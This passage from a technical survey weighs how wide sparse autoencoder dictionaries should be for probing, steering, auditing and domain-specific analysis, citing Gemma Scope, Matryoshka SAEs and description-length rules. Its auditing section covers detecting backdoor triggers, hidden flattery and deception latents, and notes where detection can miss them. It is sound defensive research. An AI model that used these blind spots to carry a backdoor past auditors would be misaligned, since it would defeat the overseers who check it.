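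An auditor can compensate for low sensitivity by testing each scenario in several wordings. If a latent misses each paraphrase independently with probability 0.415, it misses all three of three paraphrases about 7% of the time. The misses are probably not independent, so the real figure would be higher, but running extra prompts takes far less compute than training a new dictionary.

### When great width is likely to help

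The case for one very wide dictionary depends on how rare the auditor's target is. A dictionary of moderate size already represents some broad concepts. In their million-latent SAE, Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responds to many kinds of errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on a spelling mistake in ordinary English. When they clamped it to a high value, the model reported an error in correct code. An auditor who suspects that a model handles faulty code badly would gain little from 33 million more latents.

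Other findings depend on details, such as the person a model has learned to flatter or the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour (a backdoor). A narrow dictionary might show that flattery has increased without showing whom the model flatters. By the frequency rule, wide dictionaries should help most with such details. However, a phrase invented for a backdoor may not appear in the SAE's training text, and then no width would give it a latent. Training a smaller dictionary on text from the suspected domain could be a better use of the same budget.

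Absorption is a particular danger for auditors who rely on one general latent. If a deception latent doesn't activate on deception about money, an auditor who checks only that latent will miss it, but one who ranks all the latents by how much they changed could still find the more specific latent. In a narrow dictionary, hedging could cause false alarms instead.

The widest dictionary the budget allows is therefore easier to justify for auditing than for probing or steering, provided the auditor can rank its latents automatically and the training text contains enough examples. The evidence is mostly indirect, because the coverage tests counted latents for known names and OpenAI's search used only one width. A better test would be to plant behaviours in a model, some broad and some involving rare details, and give auditors dictionaries of several widths with the same L0. The number of latents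 they inspect before finding each behaviour would measure both coverage and the extra work caused by splitting.

### Auditing without a fixed dictionary

A newer method from Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder, removes the choice of width. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced it. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The researchers train the two models together with reinforcement learning, which rewards accurate reconstruction. They have applied the method to auditing.

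A natural language autoencoder's description can combine words freely, so a rare concept doesn't need its own dictionary entry. The auditor also gets text to read instead of a list of latents to label. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts this with SAEs and other earlier tools, which "don't speak for themselves". But a description can help with reconstruction without being true. The paper reports that the descriptions seem plausible and become more informative during training, but this doesn't show that each one is correct.

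Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes preliminary results on turn-averaged SAEs, which work with averages over a whole conversation turn rather than with single tokens.

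## Releasing several widths, or nesting them in one dictionary

Most researchers use SAEs from public families instead of training their own, so their choice of widths at each layer is limited to what the developers released. They can compare these widths on their own task. A Matryoshka SAE instead nests several widths in one dictionary, with the aim of removing the need to choose between them.

### The public families

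The table lists the widths of the residual stream SAEs in three large families. Llama Scope, a 2024 release, supplied the two widths that Duan compared in his steering experiment.

| Family and model | At every layer | At selected layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 16k, 65k | 32k, 131k, 262k and 524k at one layer, 1M at three |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 16k, 131k | 32k, 65k, 262k and 524k at one layer, 1M at three |
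| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 27B | none | 131k at three |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 32k, 128k | none |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 (five sizes, 270M to 27B) | 16k, 262k | 65k and 1M at four |

Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope because SAEs are too expensive for most researchers outside industry to train. They consider coverage of every layer essential for ambitious work such as circuit analysis. They released all seven widths for only one layer in each of the two smaller models, and describe these SAEs as a suite for studying feature splitting.

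Even at those layers, the SAEs differ in more than width. The narrowest trained on less text than the others, and the widest trained on more. The cleanest comparison is therefore among the five widths from 32k to 524k, which all trained on 8 billion tokens. SAEs that trained at different speeds may also have trained on different data, or on the same data in a different order.

Gemma Scope 2 makes it easier to compare widths at the same L0. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, replaced the usual JumpReLU sparsity penalty with

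$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{*}}\left(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^{*}\right)^2,$$

where $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ is the number of active latents and $L_0^{*}$ is the target. The penalty grows when the SAE uses too many latents and also when it uses too few. The targets are 10 and 100 at every layer, and 10, 50 and 150 at the four selected layers. At those four layers, the family also includes SAEs trained with other random seeds at one combination of width and L0, so a researcher can check how much results vary between training runs.

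For most work on single layers, the developers suggest starting with 262k latents and an L0 of 30 to 60, which in practice limits the work to the four selected layers. For circuit tracing, they say wider transcoders give a richer analysis but may take too much computation, in which case 16k is an option. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a page that accompanies the SAEs for one of the chat models, generally recommends 65k or 262k and suggests browsing latents of different widths on Neuronpedia. This advice is reasonable for a first attempt, but it doesn't distinguish between tasks such as probing and steering, for which the evidence on width differs.

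### Trying several widths

With a family of SAEs, a researcher who has labelled data can test each width on the task. They fit a probe to each SAE on training data, choose the SAE with the best score on validation data, and report its score on held-out test data. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes training and evaluating a range of sizes as the recommended but resource-intensive approach.

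The computation needed to train several widths depends mostly on the widest SAE. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one SAE at each of the seven widths gives about 2.1 million latents in total, twice as many as the widest has alone. Training all seven took only about 1.5 times as much computation as training the widest, because the narrower SAEs also trained on less text. Someone who already plans to train a million-latent SAE can therefore add the six narrower ones for about 50% more computation. But if 16k latents turn out to be enough, nearly all of that computation was unnecessary. Labelling effort follows the same pattern when people have to read latents at every width.

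Noise can also determine which SAE scores highest. Chanin's audit implies that one-latent probing scores have a standard deviation of about 0.009 across repeated scorings of the same SAE. If seven SAEs of different widths are equally good, their best score will be about 0.012 above the true value on average. With five L0 values at each width, the best of 35 scores will be about 0.019 above the true value. Separate test data corrects the reported score, but the researcher may still have chosen the width because of noise.

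Releasing several widths also makes results harder to compare between studies. If one team reports a latent from a 16k SAE and another uses a 262k SAE, the second team can't look up the latent by number. They have to search for a similar direction, as in the stitching experiments, and may find several partial matches or none. Public SAE families help because both teams can download the same SAE, but only if they agree on a width, an L0 and a layer. Teams can also use a second width to check a finding, as Guo and colleagues did, rather than as another chance to get a good score.

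### The benefit of width differs between layers

A researcher who studies several layers might use the same width at each one for simplicity. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested how much extra width improves reconstruction at different layers. They used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. At each layer they fitted a formula in which, for a fixed L0, the reconstruction error is proportional to

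$$M^{-\alpha},$$

where $M$ is the width. A larger exponent $\alpha$ means that extra latents help more. The exponent also depends on L0, and the main results use an L0 of 50.

The exponent was low in the middle layers, peaked about five sixths of the way through the model and fell again in the final layers. Near the peak, it was close to the value Gao and colleagues measured at a similar depth in GPT-4. At the three layers of Gemma 2 2B with a million-latent SAE, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.23. At 0.23, doubling the width cuts the error by about 15%, and at 0.12 by about 8%. Cutting the error by 20% would require 2.6 times as many latents at the layer with the highest exponent and 6.4 times as many at the layer with the lowest. At the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the 131k SAEs had a higher error than the 16k ones.

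Zaher and colleagues relate these differences to the shape of the activations at each layer, specifically their intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally, and curvature is how much the surface they form bends. The researchers estimated curvature by fitting a flat space to each activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then measuring how much more of the variation the second one missed. Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in the exponent between layers in the smaller model and 93% in the larger one. For blocks of layers left out of the fit, curvature and intrinsic dimension together predicted the exponent better than any formula based only on a layer's position.

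This happens because an SAE with few active latents adds up a few fixed directions, which can match a flat patch of activations well but can only approximate a curved one. Zaher and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents on 150 artificial surfaces, with 32 latents active each time. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as width grew. The error left at the largest width depended mainly on curvature, and the SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

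The paper also argues that some of this error would remain at a fixed L0 even with infinitely many latents. That can't be right in general, as the earlier extreme case of a separate latent for every activation shows. The paper's conclusion is more cautious, saying only that the error falls slowly as width increases over the range researchers can train.

Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, and the wider one was trained on twice as much text. The exact exponents therefore apply to Gemma Scope as Google trained it, and could change with longer training. The study measured only reconstruction, so it shows that choosing 65k latents is not equivalent across layers, but it does not show that probing or steering would work best with a different width at each layer.

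### How a Matryoshka SAE works

Bussmann and colleagues wanted one dictionary with both general and specific latents. They named the design after Russian nesting dolls, because each smaller dictionary is part of the next larger one. The latents have a fixed order, and the first $m$ latents (a prefix) must be able to reconstruct the activation without the rest. With $\mathcal{M}$ as the set of prefix sizes, the loss is

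$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big)\Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

Gao and colleagues introduced the last term, weighted here by $\alpha$, to revive dead latents. The main SAE used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536 latents. The encoder runs once, and BatchTopK then selects the active latents from the whole dictionary. Each prefix produces its own reconstruction, so the first 2,048 latents contribute to all five and the last 34,816 only to the largest.

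The smallest case has two latents, with prefixes of length one and two. In the earlier example, a general feature for words that start with S has direction $w_1$, and a specific feature for "short" has direction $w_2$. Other S words have the activation $w_1$ and make up 20% of tokens, while "short" has the activation $w_1 + w_2$ and makes up 5%. If the first latent detected only "short", the smaller prefix would reconstruct nothing on the other S words, for an average error of 0.2. Putting the general concept first is better, and the table compares three ways to do that.

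| Solution | Error with the first latent only | Error with both latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption: the general latent is silent on "short" | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| One latent along $w_1$, one along $w_2$ | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| The general latent tilts slightly towards "short" | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

An ordinary SAE minimises only the error with both latents, where absorption and the correct solution both have zero error, so the sparsity penalty favours absorption. In a Matryoshka SAE, absorption has twice the total error of the correct solution, because the smaller prefix has only the first latent to reconstruct "short". Nesting therefore adds an incentive to keep the general latent active, although absorption still uses one fewer active latent.

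The third solution, a mild form of feature hedging, has the lowest total in the table. Adding the loss for both latents changes the earlier formula for the tilt of a one-latent dictionary from $\tan 2\theta = 2q/p$ to $\tan 2\theta = q/p$, because the tilt now also causes an error in the larger prefix. With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.05$, the general latent contains about 0.12 times as much of $w_2$ as of $w_1$, compared with 0.24 in the one-latent dictionary. A general latent in a nested dictionary can therefore show less hedging than in a separate narrow SAE, but more than in an ordinary SAE with room for both concepts.

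### Evidence for nesting

Bussmann and colleagues first tried the design on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, so that specific features appeared only with their parents. In an ordinary SAE, parent latents turned off whenever a child was active. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree with only slight overlaps between latents.

The same contrast appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a version with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its latent for female names still fired on both.

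The largest test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with the same 500 million tokens and the same settings as the SAEBench dictionaries. The SAEs had 65,536 latents and L0 values from 20 to 320. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter, on average | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka SAE had far less absorption than the BatchTopK SAE, and its reconstruction was only slightly worse. At higher L0 values, the language model predicted text about equally well from either SAE's reconstructions. Matryoshka latents were also less like combinations of each other. In a separate experiment with 36,864 latents, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka latents' directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK.

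How the design responds to width matters more for the choice of policy. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that only Matryoshka SAEs got better at disentanglement as they grew wider, but much of that result comes from spurious correlation removal, which Chanin's audit called into question. The absorption results are more convincing, but they show that nesting nearly stops the harm from extra width, not that extra width helps. The two papers aren't independent tests, since they share authors and rely mainly on the same layer of the same model.

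The comparison of Matryoshka widths is also confounded by prefix size. Bussmann and colleagues normally set prefix sizes as fixed fractions of the dictionary, with the first prefix at one thirty-second, so it has 128 latents in a 4,096-latent SAE and 2,048 in a 65,536-latent one. Wider Matryoshka SAEs may therefore do better partly because their innermost dictionary is larger. Separating the two effects would require keeping the first prefix at 2,048 latents and varying only the total.

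Matryoshka SAEs don't have these advantages in every setting. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other designs at L0 above 200, and had no advantage in spurious correlation removal on Pythia-160M. Bussmann and colleagues also tested SAEs on models trained only on board games, where researchers know which features to expect. Matryoshka SAEs matched the other designs at low L0 and did slightly worse at high L0.

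### Choosing the prefixes

Training a Matryoshka SAE requires choosing prefix sizes instead of a single level of detail. Bussmann and colleagues tested different numbers of prefixes in 65k-latent SAEs trained on 200 million tokens. Three prefixes gave better loss recovered than five, but worse absorption and spurious correlation removal. Ten prefixes improved absorption slightly but made loss recovered and automated interpretability much worse. They conclude that the exact number isn't critical and that five is a reasonable balance. However, the smallest prefix also shrank, from about 8,200 latents with three prefixes to about 400 with ten, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its size from the effect of the number of prefixes.

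Sampling the prefix sizes at random during training avoids fixing them in advance. In tests with 16k SAEs, this worked about as well as fixed sizes, with slightly lower scores for probing and spurious correlation removal. But the researcher still has to choose the distribution to sample from.

The release described in *a bunch of matryoshka saes* covers every residual stream layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. It uses narrower inner dictionaries than Bussmann and colleagues did, with larger steps between them, to make the model's most frequent features easier to study. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training but still offers up to four widths per layer, so its developers evidently expected separate widths to remain useful even with nesting.

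Hedging is also most likely in small prefixes, since a first prefix of 2,048 latents is well inside the range where hedging was worst in ordinary SAEs. The loss for the larger prefixes should reduce it, as in the two-latent example, but Bussmann and colleagues didn't measure hedging. They tried giving the smaller prefixes less weight in the loss. In the two-latent example, this would reduce the tilt but also weaken the pressure against absorption. In their experiment, it improved the model's predictions from the reconstructions but made absorption worse.

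Compared with training separate SAEs, nesting saves more labelling than training time. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer than training an ordinary SAE of the same total width. Training five separate SAEs with the same widths as the prefixes would take about 80% longer, if training time is proportional to width, and would leave about 119,000 latents to label instead of 65,536. A latent also keeps its number and direction in every prefix that contains it, so results from different prefixes are easy to match. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in another training run or at another sparsity level.

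A prefix isn't a full replacement for a narrow SAE. Bussmann and colleagues compared the five prefixes of their 36,864-latent SAE with separate BatchTopK SAEs of the same widths and L0 values, and the separate SAEs explained more variance. L0 also rose from 22 in the smallest prefix to 32 in the full dictionary, so prefixes of one SAE differ in sparsity as well as width. The SAEBench scores all come from complete Matryoshka dictionaries. They support using a wide nested SAE instead of a wide ordinary one, but they don't show whether its first 2,048 latents would work as well as a separate 2,048-latent SAE on a task that needs only broad concepts.

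## Sizing a small dictionary for one dataset or domain

Researchers who need to interpret only one kind of text, such as restaurant reviews or medical questions, can train an SAE on that text alone and choose a width to suit it. The dictionary can be small enough for one person to read in full, and it takes far less text and computation to train than a general one.

### Why fewer latents can be enough

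Text from a single domain contains fewer concepts than text in general. A dictionary for restaurant reviews doesn't need a latent for Python error messages. Concepts that belong to the domain are also more frequent in it. Suppose a disease comes up once in a million tokens of general text, and only in medical text, which makes up 1% of the total. In a purely medical training set, it comes up once in 10,000 tokens. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary would then have an even chance of representing the disease with about 10,000 live latents instead of a million. A training run on 50 million tokens would include about 5,000 mentions instead of 50.

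The saving is probably smaller in practice. Medical text still has grammar, punctuation and common words, which take up latents in any dictionary, and the frequency rule may not hold for text from one domain. But the arithmetic still explains why specialised training appeals to people who study rare concepts. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) was an early proposal for such training.

### Dictionaries with 32 to 4,096 latents

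The smallest useful dictionaries come from a method for analysing text datasets, introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025). The researcher starts with texts and an outcome, such as reviews and their star ratings, and wants to know what in the text predicts the outcome. An embedding model turns each text into a single vector of 1,536 numbers. A TopK SAE trained on these vectors provides the latents, a regression selects the ones that best predict the outcome, and a language model describes each selected latent. These descriptions are the hypotheses, for example that reviews mentioning food poisoning have lower ratings.

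Movva and colleagues chose the width separately for each dataset. They tried several combinations of width and $k$, the number of latents active per text. For each combination, they fit a regression to predict the outcome from a fixed number of latents (20 for the headlines, reviews and speeches), then kept the combination that gave the best predictions on validation data.

| Dataset | Training texts | Width | $k$ |
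|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles, 5 topics to recover | 8,000 | 32 | 4 |
| Wikipedia articles, 15 topics to recover | 8,000 | 64 | 4 |
| Bills in the US Congress | 17,000 | 64 | 4 |
| News headlines | 8,800 pairs | 256 and 32 | 8 and 4 |
| Restaurant reviews | 200,000 | 1,024 | 32 |
| Excerpts from speeches in Congress | 114,000 | 4,096 | 32 |

The two Wikipedia rows use the same articles, but the best width doubled when there were 15 topics to find instead of 5. The right width therefore seems to depend on the question as well as the data, although one validation score per setting is weak evidence.

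In the documentation for their *HypotheSAEs* software, Movva and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, 64 latents for about 1,000 texts, 256 for 10,000 and 1,024 for 100,000. The width grows fourfold when the number of texts grows tenfold. With their suggested values of $k$ (4, 8 and 8), the average latent fires on about 60, 310 and 780 texts, so latents trained on larger datasets have more examples to learn from. They advise setting $k$ by the length and complexity of the texts, not by their number.

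The widths in the paper don't follow this rule closely. The speeches needed four times as many latents as the reviews, despite having little more than half as many texts. This may be because political speeches cover more subjects than restaurant reviews. For the Wikipedia articles, the rule would give over 200 latents, but 32 or 64 did best in validation. The rule is a starting point for a search, which takes little compute at these sizes.

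Even a dictionary this small can divide concepts too finely. Movva and colleagues give the example of reviews that mention prices. With 16 latents, one might fire on any mention of price, while with 32 there might be separate latents for high and low prices. With 1,024, there might be a latent only for cheap cocktails during happy hour. For researchers who want both broad and specific latents, Movva and colleagues suggest training two SAEs and letting the regression choose from both, which improved validation scores on the headlines. The software can also train a Matryoshka SAE, for instance with prefixes of 64, 256 and 1,024 latents, but they haven't tested this thoroughly.

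The method produced 20 hypotheses for each of the three real datasets (headlines, reviews and speeches). On held-out texts, 45 of the 60 were significant predictors in a regression that included the other hypotheses. The three competing methods, a topic model and two that rely more heavily on language models, had 20 to 24 significant hypotheses each. Analysing the speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with 15 hours and $70 for the slowest competitor. Movva and colleagues say they can use such small SAEs because they want the concepts of one domain, not of all language.

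None of the competitors was a wide general SAE, so the results show that a small dictionary can be enough, but not that it is better than a wide one. The review results also show signs of splitting, since six of the 15 significant hypotheses are about bad service or staff behaviour, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and another about rude or unprofessional staff. A reader might have preferred one hypothesis about staff and five on other topics.

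### Using a general dictionary on the same data

Other researchers analyse datasets with a pretrained SAE. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* argues that a large dictionary helps in finding something new because it provides many possible hypotheses. It uses an SAE with an average L0 of 121 on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. Llama only reads the texts, so any model or person could have written them. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also relies on SAEs trained on an outside corpus. It argues that training on that corpus already generated the hypotheses, and that the researcher's own data are needed only to test them.

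Dictionary width has little effect on how much data is needed to correct for testing many hypotheses. Movva and colleagues divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, which gives 0.25% for 20. Applying the same correction to every latent in a dictionary would give a threshold of 0.005% with 1,024 latents and 0.00008% with 65,536. Detecting an effect of a given size at the stricter of these two thresholds takes only about 50% more texts. Splitting is a more serious problem because it divides one large effect among many latents that each fire on few texts.

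A general dictionary avoids the need to train a new one and lets a researcher compare datasets latent by latent. A small dictionary is easier to read and fits the vocabulary of its data. It can also serve more than one analysis, since only the selection step uses the outcome. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes only that step to account for other variables the researcher specifies.

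### Medical text at the usual widths

The dictionaries described so far are used to interpret texts. An SAE meant to interpret a language model within a domain has to be trained on that model's own activations. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby did this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with about 195,000 medical questions and answers. They used the same widths as the Gemma Scope SAEs they compared against, from 16,384 to about a million latents on the larger model. The experiment therefore tests the effect of training on domain text at a given width, not whether a narrower dictionary would be enough.

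The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs across the L0 values tested, and their reconstructions preserved more of the model's prediction quality. Training them used 49 million tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion for Gemma Scope, so at equal width it took roughly a hundredth of the computation or less.

One can roughly convert this gain into an equivalent increase in width. If a general SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and a medical one leaves 15%, domain training has halved the error. At the rates Zaher and colleagues measured on Gemma 2 2B, halving the error through width alone would take about 20 times as many latents, even at the layer where error falls fastest among the three with a million-latent SAE. Those rates come from general text and may differ for medical text, but they suggest that a researcher with a narrow interest gains more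 from changing the training data than from doubling the width.

The medical SAE's latents also had more medical content. Examples include latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the femur in orthopaedic injuries. On the same kind of text, examples from Gemma Scope include latents for "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". Both sets score above 0.9 on F1 for how well a description predicts when the latent fires, so the difference wouldn't show up in this measure alone. The comparison is imperfect because the medical SAE had about 65,000 latents and the general one about 32,000.

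O'Neill and colleagues then fitted a linear map to predict each SAE's reconstruction error from the original activation. If the map works well, the error contains regular directions that the dictionary could have represented but didn't. The medical SAEs had smaller errors that were harder to predict this way, and they concluded that a domain dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features the domain requires. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because a concept that occurs in a handful of questions contributes almost nothing to the average error, so the map could miss it just as the SAE did.

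The test could still help someone choose a width. If the error remains easy to predict, the dictionary is missing something that more latents or longer training might capture. If doubling the width barely changes how predictable the error is, the extra latents are probably splitting concepts the dictionary already had. The paper's runs on the larger model aren't suited to this comparison, because the target L0 rose from 20 to about 650 as the width increased.

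### Three expansion factors for brain scans

Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) directly compared SAE widths on medical imaging data in *Med-SegLens*. They studied networks that label each part of a brain scan as healthy tissue or as one of several parts of a tumour. They trained a separate network, and a separate SAE on its activations, for each of four groups: healthy people, adults with tumours, children with tumours, and patients from sub-Saharan Africa. The SAEs used BatchTopK with an L0 of 32.

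They compared expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32 on the adult group. At 8, the latents were broad and harder to interpret. At 32, concepts split into fragments and a much larger share of the latents were dead. They chose 16 for every group because it best balanced reconstruction, live latents and interpretability.

This is a sensible way to choose, but the reason for stopping at a factor of 16 may partly be the training method. The loss Ahmed and colleagues give contains only the reconstruction error, with no term to revive dead latents. Such a term helped Gao and colleagues keep most latents alive, so a factor of 32 might look better with it. The choice also rests on properties of the dictionary, so the comparison doesn't show whether another width would have worked better for correcting the network's mistakes, which was the purpose of the study.

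Applying one factor to all four groups doesn't account for their different sizes. The largest group has 1,251 scans and the smallest has 60. If the rule of thumb for texts applied to scans, the largest group would get about six times as many latents as the smallest. The rule may not apply, because each scan yields many activation vectors, and those from one patient resemble each other in ways that separate reviews don't.

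### Objections to training on one domain

An SAE trained on a small dataset may learn the quirks of that collection instead of the concepts of the field. About 94% of the examples in *Resurrecting the Salmon* come from one set of medical entrance exam questions, so some latents could reflect how examiners write and might be of little use on a doctor's notes. O'Neill and colleagues propose training on far more varied medical text, up to 2 billion tokens or more. For small datasets, the best safeguard is to test on held-out texts, as Movva and colleagues did. Ideally, the held-out texts come from a second source, because texts from the original source share its quirks.

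Another objection is that the latents describe the dataset rather than the model. That is what someone studying what makes a headline popular wants, but understanding a model requires showing that it uses the latents, which takes an intervention. Ahmed and colleagues intervened by scaling the activations of the most active latents in scans their networks had labelled badly. The scaling improved the result in 60% to 71% of these scans, depending on the group.

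In their comparison of the groups, only 59% of the latents in the adult SAE had a close counterpart in the children's SAE, and only 19% matched between the healthy and sub-Saharan African groups. They caution that other datasets might produce still other latents. The data may not explain all of the difference, though, because each group also had its own network, and *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites evidence that SAEs trained on the same model and data with different random seeds learn substantially different latents. Training SAEs on several datasets but a single network, with at least two seeds for each dataset, would separate these causes.

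The most serious limit is that a domain dictionary may reveal little about how a model behaves outside that domain. An auditor who used a medical dictionary could miss a problem that only appears when the model writes code. There is some evidence that latents carry over to a neighbouring domain. Ahmed and colleagues applied the network for adult scans to children's scans, where it marked far too much tissue as swelling. Suppressing the relevant latents raised the overlap with the correct swelling labels from 39% to 74%. They had used the correct labels to study different suppression strengths, so 74% may be optimistic. When they applied the network for children's scans to adult scans, the same kind of edit slightly improved the swelling labels but made the average over all tissues a little worse.

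A general dictionary can also miss features, because web text is itself a particular kind of data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text had no latents for a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on chats did. But training on chats closed only about half of the gap in DeepMind's probing experiments, so domain training may not fully solve the problem. An auditor could use a general and a domain dictionary together, but would then have more latents to read.

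### Choosing a width by description length

All of these choices depended on a validation task or on somebody's judgement of the latents. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey propose a rule that needs neither. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the researcher picks the one that describes the activations in the fewest bits. Naming a token's active latents and giving their values takes at most about

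$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 M)$$

bits, where $M$ is the width and $B$ is the number of bits per value. Their example is a public SAE for GPT-2 with an L0 of 65 and about 25,000 latents. Naming one of 25,000 latents takes 14.6 bits. With 7 bits for its value, the total is $65 \times 21.6$, or about 1,405 bits per token.

Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits. The paper gives 13,993 bits for the other extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, but that figure seems to come from multiplying the two terms in the brackets. The formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin, and it is allowed some error while the two extremes are exact.

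Under this formula, each doubling of width adds one bit per active latent, so extra width reduces the total number of bits only if L0 falls enough to offset the increase. The last column gives the L0 at which each width would need the same 1,405 bits.

| Width | Bits per active latent | Break-even L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 20.6 | 68.2 |
| 25,000 | 21.6 | 65.0 |
| 50,000 | 22.6 | 62.1 |
| 100,000 | 23.6 | 59.5 |
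| 1,000,000 | 26.9 | 52.2 |

A dictionary of 50,000 latents is therefore worth using only if it reaches the same error with an L0 below about 62. This requires reducing L0 by less than 5%, so the rule makes a wide dictionary easy to justify.

The description-length criterion becomes much stricter for small datasets, because the description also has to include the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of their formula because its size doesn't grow with the amount of data. For GPT-2, a decoder with 7 bits per weight takes about 134 million bits, which is less than half a bit per token over 300 million tokens. But for 100,000 texts with 1,536-number embeddings, 1,024 latents and 8 active per text, as the rule of thumb suggests, the decoder takes 11 million bits and the descriptions of all the texts take 13.6 million. Doubling the width would shorten the total only if the number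 of active latents per text fell from 8 to below 1.5. Description length therefore gives a reason to match the width to the size of the dataset, whereas Movva and colleagues could only do this by trying different widths and comparing validation scores.

### Tests of the rule

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the rule on MNIST, a standard image dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with many widths and L0 values on the images and compared those with the same error. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments that could belong to many digits. Wide SAEs with a low L0 learned shapes close to whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description had a width and L0 between these and learned pen strokes, which different digits can share.

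The rule can also tell useful splitting from wasteful splitting. Take two concepts, A and B, that are each present on 10% of tokens. An SAE can give each its own latent, or it can split them into three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. Splitting always lowers L0, as in the earlier example of coloured shapes. To compare description lengths, Ayonrinde and colleagues use the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

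the average number of bits needed to say whether a latent with firing rate $p$ is active. If $q$ is the share of tokens with both concepts, splitting shortens the description when

$$2H(0.1 - q) + H(q) < 2H(0.1).$$

The right-hand side is 0.938 bits. If the concepts are independent, $q$ is 1% and the left-hand side is 0.954 bits, so it is better not to split. If they occur together on 5% of tokens, the left-hand side is 0.859 bits, and splitting is better. The two sides are equal when $q$ is about 2.5%, so a combined latent is worth adding when the two concepts appear together at least about 2.5 times as often as they would by chance.

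Absorption is harder to prevent with this rule. Suppose "animal" applies to 10% of tokens and "bird" to half of those. An SAE with absorption has one latent for birds and another for all other animals, which takes 0.573 bits. Two latents that follow their concepts exactly take 0.755 bits if they are encoded independently, so the rule favors absorption, as a sparsity penalty does. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a hierarchical code that includes the bird latent only when the animal latent is active. This takes 0.569 bits, barely less than absorption.

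There is much less evidence for language models than for digits. The GPT-2 example compares one existing SAE with two extremes and doesn't look for the best width in between. Finding it would mean training many SAEs and keeping those with equal error, which Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge may take a lot of computation. On MNIST, they noticed that the description started to lengthen at about the width where dead latents became more common. The share of dead latents might therefore be a guide that takes less computation, though the MNIST experiments didn't test the link systematically. Ahmed and colleagues used this share as one of their criteria.

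The rule also requires judgement, because the researcher has to decide how much reconstruction error to accept, and a stricter limit can favour a different width. A short description doesn't guarantee that the latents suit a task. A concept found once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to the average description length or the average error, so an auditor following the rule has no reason to prefer a dictionary that includes it. Researchers could test the rule directly on public SAE families by computing the description length of SAEs with different widths but equal error, then checking whether the one with the shortest description also does best at probing, steering or finding a planted behaviour.
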